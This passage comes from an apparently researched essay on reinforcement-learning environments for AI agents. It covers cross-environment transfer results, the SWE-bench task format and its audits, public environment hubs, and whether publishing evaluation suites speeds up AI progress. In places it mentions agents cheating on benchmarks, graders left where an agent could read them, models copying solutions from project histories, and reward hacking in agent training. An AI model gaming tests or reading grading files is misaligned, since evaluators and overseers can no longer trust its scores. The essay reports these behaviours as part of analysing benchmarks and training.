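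| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |

The model gained about 41 points on average in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points in the others. It improved in 15 of the 20 pairings of a training environment with an unseen one. The 3-billion-parameter model gained an average of about 51 points in its training environment and 3.3 points in the others.

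Transfer worked best where two environments needed a similar skill. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18.5 points, because the model had learned to search for key details. The untrained model tended to paste the whole instruction into the search box. Transfer to ALFWorld was poor, which Xi and colleagues attribute partly to its strict rules and unhelpful feedback. ALFWorld answers every invalid action with "Nothing happens."

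Training on BabyAI cut the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI gives the agent a list of valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues concluded that the model had come to rely on the list. The same training raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4, so whether training in one environment helps or hurts performance in another can depend on the model.

Training on several environments one after another worked fairly well. A model trained on WebShop and then TextCraft scored 82.5 on TextCraft, slightly better than one trained on TextCraft alone, and its WebShop score barely fell. But adding BabyAI after TextCraft lowered the WebShop score from 38.3 to 23.0, so training on a bad environment can undo some of the gains from a good one.

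A team at Meta (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) got worse results with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*. They used WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory. They first trained the model on examples so that it had some ability in all four environments, then ran reinforcement learning on one environment at a time. After each run, its scores fell on all three of the other environments. Part of this loss was presumably forgetting, since the initial training had included examples from three of the environments.

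Liu and colleagues also found that realism didn't explain which environments preserved skills best. Training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, preserved them better than training on ALFWorld's realistic chores. Environments seemed to do better if they gave the agent a lot of information to sort through and required long plans. Adding irrelevant details to what the agent saw generally improved its performance in unseen environments. Corecraft has plenty of irrelevant information and many multi-step tasks, which might explain its results just as well as realism does. Liu and colleagues compared only four environments, though, so their finding is tentative.

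### Can one environment stand in for another?

The results from Xi and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how well one environment replaces another. For each test environment, the table compares the 7-billion-parameter model's gain from training on it directly with the largest gain from training on any of the other four:

| Test environment | Gain from direct training | Best substitute | Gain from the substitute | Share of direct gain |
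|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | 21.8 | SearchQA | 13.3 | 61% |
| WebShop | 57.9 | SearchQA | 18.5 | 32% |
| TextCraft | 47.3 | WebShop | 7.1 | 15% |
| SearchQA | 14.9 | WebShop | 2.1 | 14% |
| ALFWorld | 65.4 | TextCraft | 4.9 | 8% |

In four of the five cases, even the best substitute provided less than a third of the benefit. SearchQA is a fairly useful substitute for WebShop, but WebShop is almost useless as a substitute for SearchQA.

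These percentages understate the gains for a lab that sets out to replace a particular suite. Such a lab would order tasks like the suite's, such as the terminal tasks that Surge wrote in the style of Terminal-Bench, rather than train a model on a crafting game to teach it household chores. The percentages are more relevant to a lab that has bought many environments but none for the skill in question.

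GLM 4.6 gained 11 points in Corecraft's simulated shop and 7 on Toolathlon, whereas the small Qwen model gained 41 points in its training environment and 3 elsewhere. The most likely explanation is that the models learned different things. GLM 4.6 could already call software functions correctly more than 90% of the time, so training could improve habits that help with most office work, such as checking dates and completing every step. The Qwen models had to learn each environment's own rules, and knowing which commands ALFWorld accepts doesn't help with shopping tasks.

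If that explanation is right, purchased environments should replace a public suite fairly well when the suite mainly tests general working habits, but much less well when it requires an unusual tool or specialist knowledge that none of the purchased tasks cover.

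## What do public suites supply that labs do not get elsewhere?

Public suites can contribute to commercial training even when a lab never trains on their files. A lab could have bought terminal tasks from Surge instead of training on Terminal-Bench, but Surge had copied the format of its tasks from public suites and used public benchmarks to show that the tasks worked. Public suites contribute more directly to smaller developers, several of which train on free environments and say which ones.

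### A format that vendors copied

The most widely copied part of SWE-bench is probably its grader. It reuses tests a project's maintainers have already written, so anyone who copies the method gets a grader with almost no extra work. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, the 2024 announcement of the checked subset, labels the two groups of tests FAIL_TO_PASS and PASS_TO_PASS.

Environment sellers now use those labels for a type of product. One founder told Barber and Denain that coding environments had started out as simple tasks of this type but were becoming more like an engineer's actual job, with GitHub, a code editor and Linear, a program for tracking work. Surge still used the older format for most of the private tasks in its 2026 experiment.

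Developers that build their own tasks have also copied the public format. *GLM-5* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Z.ai collects bug reports and their fixes from real projects and filters out poor ones. Software then works out how to install each project and run its tests, and a language model writes code to read the results. This lets Z.ai sort the tests into the same two groups.

Researchers have also varied how they make these tasks, and Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* (July 2026) lists many of the resulting datasets. SWE-smith adds bugs to working code and keeps the tests that catch them, which has produced 88,130 tasks in eight programming languages. SWE-rebench V2 keeps collecting recent fixes from GitHub, so newer models are less likely to have been trained on them. Terminal-Lego is modeled on Terminal-Bench instead, with about 13,800 tasks made from Stack Overflow questions.

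Anyone who copies the format also copies its main weakness, which is that the maintainer's tests are written for one particular fix and may check the exact wording of an error message or the name of an internal function. An agent that repairs the bug in a different but equally good way then fails, and training discourages correct work. Prime Intellect points out that the usual check, running the maintainer's own fix, can't reveal this fault because that fix always passes its own tests.

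### Prime Intellect's hub

When Prime Intellect opened its environments hub in August 2025, startups were selling environments exclusively to a handful of large labs. The company's *Environments Hub* (2025) warns that open models will fall further behind if good environments remain expensive and closed. The hub had more than 400 environments within two months. By May 2026, the company's *Own Your Intelligence* advertised over 2,500.

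Prime Intellect's *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (2025) sets bounties of $100–500 for simple jobs meant for first-time builders and $1,000 to more than $5,000 for harder ones. If a harder job reimplements an established benchmark, the builder has to reproduce the known scores of several models before getting paid. This check on the builder's work wouldn't be possible with a completely new environment.

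The total number of environments on the hub is a poor measure of how much useful training material it holds. In the talk *RL Environments at Scale*, Prime Intellect's Will Brown (2025) mentions games, reimplementations of research papers and original tasks, as well as benchmarks that builders have extended with new data for reinforcement learning. He told Sequoia Capital that the most popular environments tend to be the examples in the documentation, such as the word game Wordle. In October 2025 the hub had only about 80 reviewed implementations.

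The collection that Prime Intellect released in July 2026 is much more useful for training agents. It offers 23 public task sets, with about 365,000 tasks in total, through a single interface that works for both evaluation and reinforcement learning. The sets include SWE-bench Verified, the harder SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2 and OpenAI's BrowseComp, which consists of difficult web-research questions. The well-known benchmarks account for roughly 6,000 tasks, or less than 2%. Most of the rest come from sets that researchers published for training.

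Free tasks still take work to use. For several coding sets, Prime Intellect checked that each task's tests failed before any change and passed after the reference fix, with up to ten retries to identify unreliable ones:

| Set of tasks | Original tasks | Tasks kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 99% |
| SWE-Lego | 4,432 | 4,323 | 98% |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 85% |
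| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 47% |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 | 20% |

The figure for SWE-rebench V2 is low partly because Prime Intellect dropped whole programming languages whose containers didn't work. Prime Intellect also found that R2E-Gym and Multi-SWE left grading files where an agent could read them, so it hid those files until scoring. Other developers can now download the cleaned versions instead of repeating this work.

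Stricter checks remove even more tasks. Prime Intellect confirmed that all 14,600 tasks in TMax, a public set of terminal tasks, would start up. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes a more demanding filter for 14,399 of them, in which GPT-5.4 judged each task against a rubric and a capable agent had to solve it. About 3,500 (24%) passed. Some of the rejected tasks were sound but too hard for that agent, so a lab with a stronger agent might still want them.

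*Towards Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Large Decision Models* (Kulak, 2026) describes about 15,000 environments gathered from 146 software libraries on GitHub. Most are games or control problems, such as moving a robot arm or managing warehouse stock. Kulak used about 3,000 of the environments to train a small model of 308 million parameters, which matched specialised agents on about 1,000 of them. Starting from a language model gave no measurable improvement in early tests. The project shows that one company can partly automate finding, checking and packaging public environments, but it provides very little evidence about training agents for office or software work.

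### Who trains on public environments?

The clearest example is *INTELLECT-3* (2025), which reports that Prime Intellect used open environments from its own hub for everything from training to evaluating its model. The company started with GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model from Z.ai, and trained it on 512 GPUs for two months, including trial runs. The software engineering environments could load tasks in the R2E-Gym, SWE-smith and Multi-SWE-bench formats.

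INTELLECT-3 beat GLM-4.5-Air, Z.ai's finished version of the same base model, on all six benchmarks that Prime Intellect reported. On the coding test LiveCodeBench, for example, it scored 69.3% and GLM-4.5-Air scored 61.5%. But these benchmarks cover mathematics, science, general knowledge and short programming problems, so they don't show how much the public agentic environments helped with agentic work. Prime Intellect also used only a small part of the hub.

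NVIDIA relies on public environments too, although it could afford to buy its own. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), it took bug reports and ready-made containers from SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and SWE-rebench. A stronger open model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, attempted the tasks, and NVIDIA trained its model to imitate the transcripts. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) names the same three sources. NVIDIA publishes most of its reinforcement-learning environments, which a vendor's contract might not allow, so it may have reasons besides price to use free ones.

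A lab can also turn a small benchmark into a very large training set. NVIDIA took 565 expert-written questions from SecQue, a public benchmark about companies' financial filings, and rewrote them for different S&P 500 companies and years. Language models then paraphrased the questions, wrote five candidate answers to each and chose the best. *Nemotron 3 Super* reports 366,243 questions with answers after filtering, or about 650 for every original. Many of these must be very similar, but NVIDIA got the experts' judgement about what to ask from the public benchmark.

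Academic groups have even fewer alternatives. *R2E-Gym* (2025) had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempt its tasks and collected 3,321 successful transcripts. It used only projects that don't appear in SWE-bench, so that SWE-bench would remain a fair test. The 32-billion-parameter model trained on those transcripts scored 34.4%, according to the comparison in *SWE-TRACE* (2026). Another model with the same starting point, trained on SWE-Gym, scored 20.6%. The two used different agent programs, so the tasks may not explain the whole gap.

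Free tasks make a large difference to a developer with a small budget. Prime Intellect gives settings for training GLM-4.5-Air on Scale-SWE in two days on six servers. If each server has eight GPUs that rent for $3 an hour each, the computing costs about $7,000. Buying 1,000 coding tasks at $200 each would add $200,000, nearly 30 times the computing cost.

Larger open-weight developers seem to depend less on public tasks. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding agent trained on about 120,000 environments. Xiaomi says it built its own training suite, and it measured the agent's progress on SWE-bench Verified and the multilingual version of SWE-bench. Z.ai's pipeline for GLM-5 starts from public code rather than from tasks others have built. Reflection, however, included open-source collections in its training pool.

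The evidence that smaller developers depend on public environments is much stronger than the evidence on whether frontier labs do, because frontier labs don't publish comparable lists.

### Checking a gain

Companies that keep their environments private still use public ones. Brown told Sequoia Capital that builders compare a private environment with a public one for similar work to see which trains a model better. They also run familiar benchmarks during training to check that the model is learning more than the private environment's quirks.

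Public tests also let outsiders check a lab's claims. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit research organisation, wanted to run SWE-bench Pro on many models. It first reproduced the scores OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4 to make sure its own setup worked (*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*). CAIS needed no help from OpenAI's training staff, but it would have had to take the scores on trust if only OpenAI had held the benchmark.

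Two scores on the same benchmark aren't always comparable. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, and Epoch AI uses 484. Leaving out 16 tasks could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and probably changes it far less. The agent program matters more. Epoch AI's scores rose significantly in February 2026 after it upgraded its agent program, test environments and token limits. A buyer who wants to know whether a vendor's tasks improved a model needs results from before and after training, measured with the same setup.

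Terminal-Bench has made such comparisons easier by providing a shared way to package and run benchmarks. The project planned to convert other benchmarks into its format, including MLE-Bench and RE-Bench, which test machine-learning work, and Cybench, which tests hacking skills. Converting a benchmark also makes it easier to use as training material.

### Learning to build environments

One interviewee told Barber and Denain that the best people to build training tasks are probably those who have created benchmarks that others actually use. This is only one opinion, but a plausible reason for it is that many teams run a popular benchmark and report its broken tests and the ways agents cheat on it. Someone who builds tasks under contract for a single customer gets much less criticism to learn from.

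Several companies that sell training data or environments have also worked on public benchmarks. Bespoke Labs, which builds the simulated companies that Dina describes, helped make OpenThoughts-TBLite, a set of 100 tasks for improving terminal agents. Its partner Snorkel AI also made Senior SWE-Bench, whose 50 public tasks cover investigation and design as well as bug fixing. Scale AI made SWE-bench Pro.

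A vendor's public benchmarks are good advertising because labs can read the tasks and look for weak graders. Labs can't easily judge the vendor's private tasks before buying them. Prime Intellect invites companies to advertise this way by displaying samples of their work on its hub.

The hub also gives beginners a way into the field. Johannes Hagemann of Prime Intellect told Sequoia Capital that people usually start with simple games and go on to more complex environments. The company's residency programme, which has had more than 500 applicants, began with eight to ten people and grew to about 15. The residents, some of them graduate students and others with full-time jobs, have built environments for software engineering, medicine and cybersecurity. It is unclear how many go on to work for labs or vendors, but both need people who can build environments.

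### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 because many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair. Some had tests that rejected correct fixes, and others gave the agent too little information. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three people checking each, and OpenAI kept 500. Epoch AI later estimated that 5–10% of those still had errors, a rate it considered relatively low.

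Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's investigation of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82.

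Even if the 362 tasks that OpenAI didn't audit were all sound, those 82 faulty tasks would make up about 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every sound task and failed every faulty one would score about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time, so there was little room left to measure further improvement.

Most of the faults were in the tests. In one task, involving the Python code checker pylint, the tests required a new function named "get_annotation", but that name wasn't in the bug report. In another, the maintainer had fixed three problems at once, and the tests checked all three even though the agent saw a description of only one.

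Some models passed faulty tasks, apparently because they had memorised the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One, for the web framework Django, required a parameter called "edit_only" that the bug report didn't specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. A test that requires an unguessable name therefore favours models that have already seen the fix.

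OpenAI then looked for signs that models had seen the answers. It used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the maintainer's fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Because GPT-5 had access to the answers, OpenAI used another model to check that its prompts hadn't revealed too much.

This means that an agent's score depended partly on what was in its training data. It doesn't prove that anyone trained on the benchmark deliberately, because the projects are public and labs routinely train on public code. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same.

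Even when an agent passes the tests without cheating, its code can be worse than the result suggests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) supports Reed's point that maintainers would reject many passing solutions. The four maintainers who reviewed the agents' changes came from three of the benchmark's 12 projects, which account for 95 of its 500 tasks, so the rejection rate might differ in the other nine.

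OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit in which AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of the tasks (27%) to be broken, while human engineers judged 249 (34%) to be broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation about five months after making it.

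Others had also found problems. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, concluded that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories. The maintainers have since released a second version with 642 public tasks.

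OpenAI traces many of these faults to how developers build such benchmarks. Open-source contributors write bug reports and tests for each other, often after a long discussion, and don't intend them as a complete specification for a stranger. Reusing those tests made the SWE-bench format easy to copy, so commercial and in-house tasks built the same way probably have similar faults. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models.

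SWE-bench Verified is still useful to people who work with weaker models. In November 2026, *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* used it to compare different selections of SWE-gym training tasks for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. The researchers tracked progress on 100 of the benchmark's tasks, favouring ones that the untrained model solved about half the time, and kept the others for the final test. They had to exclude two tasks that an agent could pass without changing any code. Qwen may have seen some of the published fixes, but they compared each trained model with the same untrained one, which should cancel out much of that advantage.

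## Does the market show that publishing a suite changes little?

People who want to publish an agentic evaluation suite can point to the market for RL environments and reason as follows:

1. A frontier lab can buy or build tasks that have the same training value as the suite.
2. If nobody published the suite, the lab would get such tasks at about the same time anyway.
3. So publishing the suite adds little to what the lab's models can do.

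The argument is valid for a frontier lab that would use the suite as training material. The market is good evidence that labs can get equivalent tasks, but much weaker evidence about when they would do so, because a price list shows only what a lab could order. The argument also leaves out the effects a suite has as a shared test or a target, and developers who can't afford vendors' prices.

### The cost of replacing 500 tasks

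The table below shows the range of costs for a suite of 500 tasks at vendors' prices. The last column compares each cost with Anthropic's computing bill from July 2025 to June 2026, which was about $13.95 billion, or $1.6 million an hour.

| Price per task | Cost of 500 tasks | Share of $1 billion | Time Anthropic took to spend as much on computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $100,000 | 0.01% | about 4 minutes |
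| $2,000 | $1 million | 0.1% | about 38 minutes |
| $20,000 | $10 million | 1% | about 6 hours |

The first two prices are the ends of the usual range, and $20,000 is a rare price for an unusually complex software task. The $1 billion is what Anthropic discussed spending on environments. If it spent a quarter of that, every share in the table would be four times as large, and the most expensive version would take 4% of the budget.

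A suite that runs in office software would cost more, because the lab would also need copies of the programs. Three good copies at $300,000 each would add $900,000, and two engineers working for three months, at $600,000 a year each, would add $300,000. With tasks at $2,000 each, the total would be $2.2 million, or about what Anthropic spends on computing in an hour and a half.

A frontier lab could therefore afford to replace almost any suite of this size. That does not establish whether it would do so in time or how much the tasks would have helped.

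### A simple model of the effect

The model below is illustrative. Nobody has published the numbers it would need for a frontier lab. Let *n* be the number of tasks that a lab already has for the skill a suite covers, and suppose that training on them raises the pass rate for that skill by

**gain in percentage points = 20 × n ÷ (n + 1,000)**

The first 1,000 tasks then add 10 points, and no number of tasks can add more than 20. The early part of the curve is plausible, since training on 1,000 Corecraft tasks raised a model's held-out pass rate by about 11 points.

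Publishing a suite of 500 tasks moves the lab from *n* tasks to *n* + 500. If the lab would have obtained equivalent tasks a few months later, it keeps the advantage only for those months:

**counterfactual effect = (gain with n + 500 tasks − gain with n tasks) × months of delay**

The unit is a point-month, meaning a pass rate one percentage point higher for one month.

| Relevant tasks the lab already has | Points added by the suite | Effect if the lab would have caught up in 1 month | Effect if it would have taken 6 months |
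|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7 | 6.7 point-months | 40 point-months |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 12 |
| 10,000 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.006 |

Increasing the delay from one month to six multiplies the effect by six, while reducing the number of relevant tasks the lab already has from 10,000 to zero multiplies it by about 84. The number of existing tasks is therefore the most important assumption in this version.

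That depends on how quickly returns diminish. If a lab needed 10,000 tasks instead of 1,000 to get half of the possible gain, the suite would add 0.95 points for a lab starting with no tasks and 0.24 points for a lab that already had 10,000. The difference shrinks to a factor of four, and the delay becomes just as important.

The *n* in this formula should count a lab's tasks for a given skill, not its total stock of tasks. Reflection trained on nearly a million tasks, but if none of them involved planning a laboratory experiment, its *n* for that skill was close to zero. Tasks for other skills help a little. In experiments by Xi and colleagues, training on the best substitute for one household environment gave only 8% of the gain from training on that environment directly.

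The price of a task isn't in the formula, so it can affect the result only by changing the delay. For a frontier lab, the sums above are too small to cause much delay. But a lab that could easily afford a suite still goes without it for six months if nobody there thinks of ordering it until then.

### Better environments as part of the trend

Ryan Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research gives probably the best general reason to expect a small effect. He was answering people who thought labs had expanded their computing for reinforcement learning but used poor environments, and who therefore expected a sudden jump in AI progress once the labs got good ones.

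Greenblatt doubted this because he thought better environments had already driven a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. He attributes AI's fairly steady improvement to many hard-won advances, each of which feels like a huge deal to the people working on it. He sees better environments as the latest of these. A lab that puts more effort into them usually takes it from other work that was nearly as useful, so the overall trend continues.

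He allows that progress could speed up if labs had so far got little value from good environments and if environments were a much better use of resources than the alternatives. He saw no good public evidence for that.

He also considered the possibility that labs were botching their largest training runs and would soon fix the problem. He thought the fix would be worth at most about a fourfold increase in effective compute, because a lab could train at a quarter of the scale until it had solved the problem. He estimated that a fourfold increase was worth around half a year of progress.

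We can use that last figure to roughly estimate a single suite's effect. Suppose a suite helped a lab as much as 1% more effective compute would, which is probably generous for 500 tasks in a field where the lab already has thousands. If a factor of four in effective compute is worth half a year, a factor of 1.01 is worth about 1.3 days.

However, Greenblatt was asking whether progress would rise above its trend, while the publisher of a suite needs to know what would happen without the suite. He says that progress would have slowed without the advances that make up the trend. If public suites are among those advances, they matter even though progress stays on trend. His point about shifting effort is the main reason in his argument to expect a small effect from one suite, and it would apply whether or not progress has stayed on the trend he had in mind in 2025.

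Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) offers some direct evidence that people at labs don't need outsiders to tell them what to work on. Christiano wrote the post at the request of ARC Evals, when he was executive director of its parent organisation, the Alignment Research Center. He points out that people who work with language models every day already have a strong intuitive picture of the models' strengths and weaknesses. Published measurements are therefore most useful to everybody else, and the people pushing progress fastest seem the least influenced by them.

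He cites chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, as an example of how readily the field reinvents things. The technique appeared several times independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and people at OpenAI had discussed it before they trained GPT-3.

### Do high prices mean that good tasks are scarce?

The price list could also support the opposite conclusion. If good tasks were easy to get, competition would have pushed their price down, and labs wouldn't pay $2,000 for one or four times as much for exclusive rights. Vendors told Barber and Denain that it was hard to produce tasks in bulk without losing quality. On this reading, someone who publishes 500 well-tested tasks is giving away something labs are short of.

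The objection is partly right. Anyone who cites a billion-dollar budget as evidence that a suite is cheap to replace must also accept that labs have a use for more tasks. A lab that pays $2,000 for a task presumably expects at least that much value from it.

But a lab could still buy 500 tasks easily even if supply falls short of the labs' total demand. Brendan Foody of Mercor said that some frontier labs might buy 50,000 tasks a month, and 500 is 1% of that. Part of the price also pays for experts' time, which would cost money even if experts were plentiful. Scarcity seriously weakens the argument only where very few people can write the tasks, because even a lab with plenty of money might then have to wait.

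### What does a free suite save?

A lab that could replace a suite still saves money by downloading one, but at the usual prices it saves $100,000 to $1 million, which is too little to change what a frontier lab trains.

The time saved could matter more. Suppose ordering, writing and checking 500 tasks takes three months. In the model, a lab with 1,000 relevant tasks would gain 2 points for those three months, or 6 point-months. But the wait delays only one skill, because the lab has plenty of other work for its researchers and chips in the meantime.

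Published tasks also need some checking and repair. A lab that wants to keep a published suite as a test of its own models has to buy similar tasks for training, so the suite doesn't reduce what it spends on training tasks.

### A skill nobody had thought to order

Vendors can fill only the orders they get. If no one at any lab has thought of commissioning tasks in which an agent reconciles two companies' accounts after a merger, there is no market for such tasks, even if Mercor has plenty of accountants available to write them. A published suite can then supply both the idea and the tasks. This objection directly challenges the premise that labs would have got equivalent tasks at about the same time.

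One reply is that chain of thought was invented repeatedly. Christiano also mentions LangChain and Auto-GPT as the kind of tools that people explored independently several times. He was sceptical that innovations like these depended on any particular person or publication. Labs also employ people to choose valuable new tasks, and they can read what customers ask their agents to do.

One weakness of these examples is that chain of thought is a simple trick that anyone with a good model could find in an afternoon, whereas creating several hundred graded tasks in an unfamiliar profession requires somebody to choose the profession, recruit its members and work out how to score the tasks. There is also a selection effect, because we can list the ideas that several people had at once but not the ones that labs overlooked.

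The idea behind SWE-bench, grading an agent with a project's own tests, probably mattered more than the files, and its format became a standard product. Somebody else would surely have thought of the idea before long. The counterfactual effect of publishing SWE-bench depends on how long that would have taken, and nobody knows whether it would have been two months or a year.

A low price does nothing to answer this objection. Of all the objections, it does the most damage to the inference from the market.

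### A shared target

A popular public suite can get many developers working on the same skill in the same month, because they all want to top the same leaderboard, whereas a private order affects only one lab. One participant replying to the forum question *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV* (expected value) thought that benchmarks slightly speed up AI in this way. The participant added that benchmarks encourage investment and give companies better tools for measuring progress.

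Greenblatt's point about shifting effort applies here. Researchers who spend a month raising their score on a new suite can't spend that month on something else, so the suite may change the direction of progress more than its speed. That is reassuring if the suite measures bookkeeping, but much less so if it measures AI research or hacking, where a change of direction could be what the publisher wanted to avoid.

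The history of ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs, makes the objection more worrying. A critic raised it in the comments on Daniel Kokotajlo's *My pitch for the AI Village* (2025), which asked people to fund a public project that watches AI agents at work. The critic said Kokotajlo hadn't thought hard enough about counterfactual effects, and that ImageNet "got everything going" more than a decade ago. ImageNet was both training material and the basis of a contest, and researchers trained the neural network AlexNet on it. Greenblatt names AlexNet as the start of one of perhaps two advances in the last 20 years or so that broke the trend.

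One reply to the critic is that ImageNet is the most influential benchmark in the field's history, and that most benchmarks never set off a breakthrough. But a rare large effect can contribute as much to the average as the ordinary small ones, and a market price gives no information about it. If a new suite had a one-in-a-thousand chance (an invented figure) of bringing a breakthrough forward by a year, the expected acceleration would be about nine hours. However, today's labs already have large budgets and many targets, so a new public suite has less room to change their plans than ImageNet had.

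### Developers who can't buy a replacement

The premises are about frontier labs, but smaller developers gain more from a free suite. Prime Intellect's settings for training a mid-sized model on public coding tasks imply a computing bill of about $7,000. The cheapest replacement in the table costs $100,000, about 14 times as much, so a group budgeting for a $7,000 training run would probably go without one.

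However, smaller developers can use other free material. Prime Intellect's 2026 collection has about 365,000 public tasks, so another 500 coding tasks would increase it by about 0.14%. Going without a new suite would be a greater loss for a group that wanted to train a skill that no free tasks covered.

How much this objection matters depends on what the publisher is worried about. If the worry is how soon the most capable models arrive, gains for small developers matter mainly because they put competitive pressure on the leaders. But those gains are the main effect of publishing if the publisher is worried about how many groups can build a capable agent, or how closely open models follow closed ones, and then it doesn't matter that Anthropic could have bought the same tasks.

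### Many small effects

If fifty publishers each release a suite that adds 1% to effective compute, together they bring AI progress forward by about two months. Each publisher may still find its own release acceptable, because one suite speeds up AI by only a day.

That total is too high if the suites overlap. In the model, the first 500 tasks for a skill add 6.7 points, the next 500 add 3.3, and each further 500 adds less, so fifty suites of repository repairs would add far less than fifty times the effect of the first.

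Overlap also weakens the original argument, because a lab that could do without any one of fifty similar public suites might not be able to do without all of them. Vendors copied the format of public suites, and several developers trained on public tasks or took their methods from them. Some of the alternatives that make a new suite replaceable today therefore exist because other people published earlier.

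The argument is therefore more useful to someone deciding about a single suite than to a funder deciding about a whole programme. Ajeya Cotra was in the funder's position in 2023, when her team was about to invite proposals for many new measurements at once. In an email reproduced in the *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs*, she told the people she consulted that she expected the work to shorten the time until superhuman AI. She thought it was still worth doing because it could convince people that AI might advance quickly, if that was true, and make it possible to tie precautions to what models can do.

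### Christiano's case for sharing

Christiano's case for publishing doesn't depend on suites being replaceable either. In his post, he explicitly includes tasks and evaluation frameworks for agents in the information he wants people to share. He accepts that sharing can speed up AI by attracting investment from people who had underestimated the models and by helping researchers see what to fix. He thinks the benefits are greater, because developers who underestimate a model take too few precautions and governments respond to evidence of dangerous capabilities. His "wild guess" was that the benefits were five to ten times as large as the harm from acceleration.

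Part of his reasoning is that acceleration now partly pays itself back. If investors and researchers pick the easy improvements today, fewer will remain when AI is more powerful. He guessed that speeding up progress by one day in 2023 through better agents would give back half a day later on, and said he was sympathetic to estimates anywhere from zero to 0.9. He also guessed that a day of preparation is worth at least twice as much once AI systems are very powerful. The trade then works out as follows:

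| Time given back later | Value of that time, if a later day counts double | Value of the day lost now | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.5 days | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 days | 1.8 | 1 | +0.8 |

His central guess is that the acceleration does no net harm, which helps explain why he was much less worried about it than many of his readers.

Agents have changed a great deal since 2023, when developers built them mostly by prompting. Auto-GPT, for example, prompted a language model to break a goal into steps that a person could follow, and then to carry out each step. Christiano regarded this as an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. He thought such agents might become as useful as people before any serious reward hacking appeared.

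Labs now train agents end to end with reinforcement learning, and reward hacking is one of their most common problems. In 2023, evaluation suites were mostly used to measure how good an agent was, but now a lab can also run the same files in a training loop. Christiano's claim that insiders learn little from published measurements may still be true, but it doesn't cover a lab that trains on the tasks.

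It is also doubtful now that faster progress on agents would be offset by slower progress later. Christiano expected a large offset because companies were spending billions on scaling up models and, he supposed, perhaps only millions on agents. Early work on agents would then use up improvements that much larger spending would otherwise have found later. He says in a footnote that the offset is naturally positive in areas with little investment and negative in areas with a lot. Training agents has since become a major expense for every frontier lab. By his own reasoning, half a day is probably too high an estimate of the offset today, and it could even be negative, meaning that acceleration now leads to more acceleration later.

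His other main argument doesn't depend on how labs build agents. If governments and the public are badly wrong about what AI can do, good measurements help them, and probably help more as systems become more powerful. So the case for sharing results has held up better than the case for sharing trainable tasks.

### The case for keeping suites from labs

Kokotajlo, who pledged $100,000 to the AI Village, shares much of Christiano's outlook. The project gave four agents a computer each, a group chat and open-ended goals such as raising money for charity, and let the public watch. Kokotajlo worried most that researchers at AI companies would see the agents' limitations and fix them. He pointed out that the same objection applies to any serious evaluation group, including METR and Apollo Research, which he thought were probably doing good.

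A commenter on the pitch disagreed, calling capability evaluations "probably net negative by default" unless their makers work to prevent labs from optimizing against them. At a minimum, the commenter thought, labs should never have direct access. Someone asked in reply whether that logic also meant recommending that AI companies keep quiet about what their models can do. The commenter answered that telling people how capable a model is seems fine, but that a test a company can run repeatedly is dangerous because it lets the company learn after every change whether its model has improved.

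This distinction applies well to reinforcement learning. A livestream of four agents planning a party gives a researcher some ideas, but a suite with automatic graders can score a million attempts. The person who had asked about keeping quiet then conceded that it matters whether companies already have the information.

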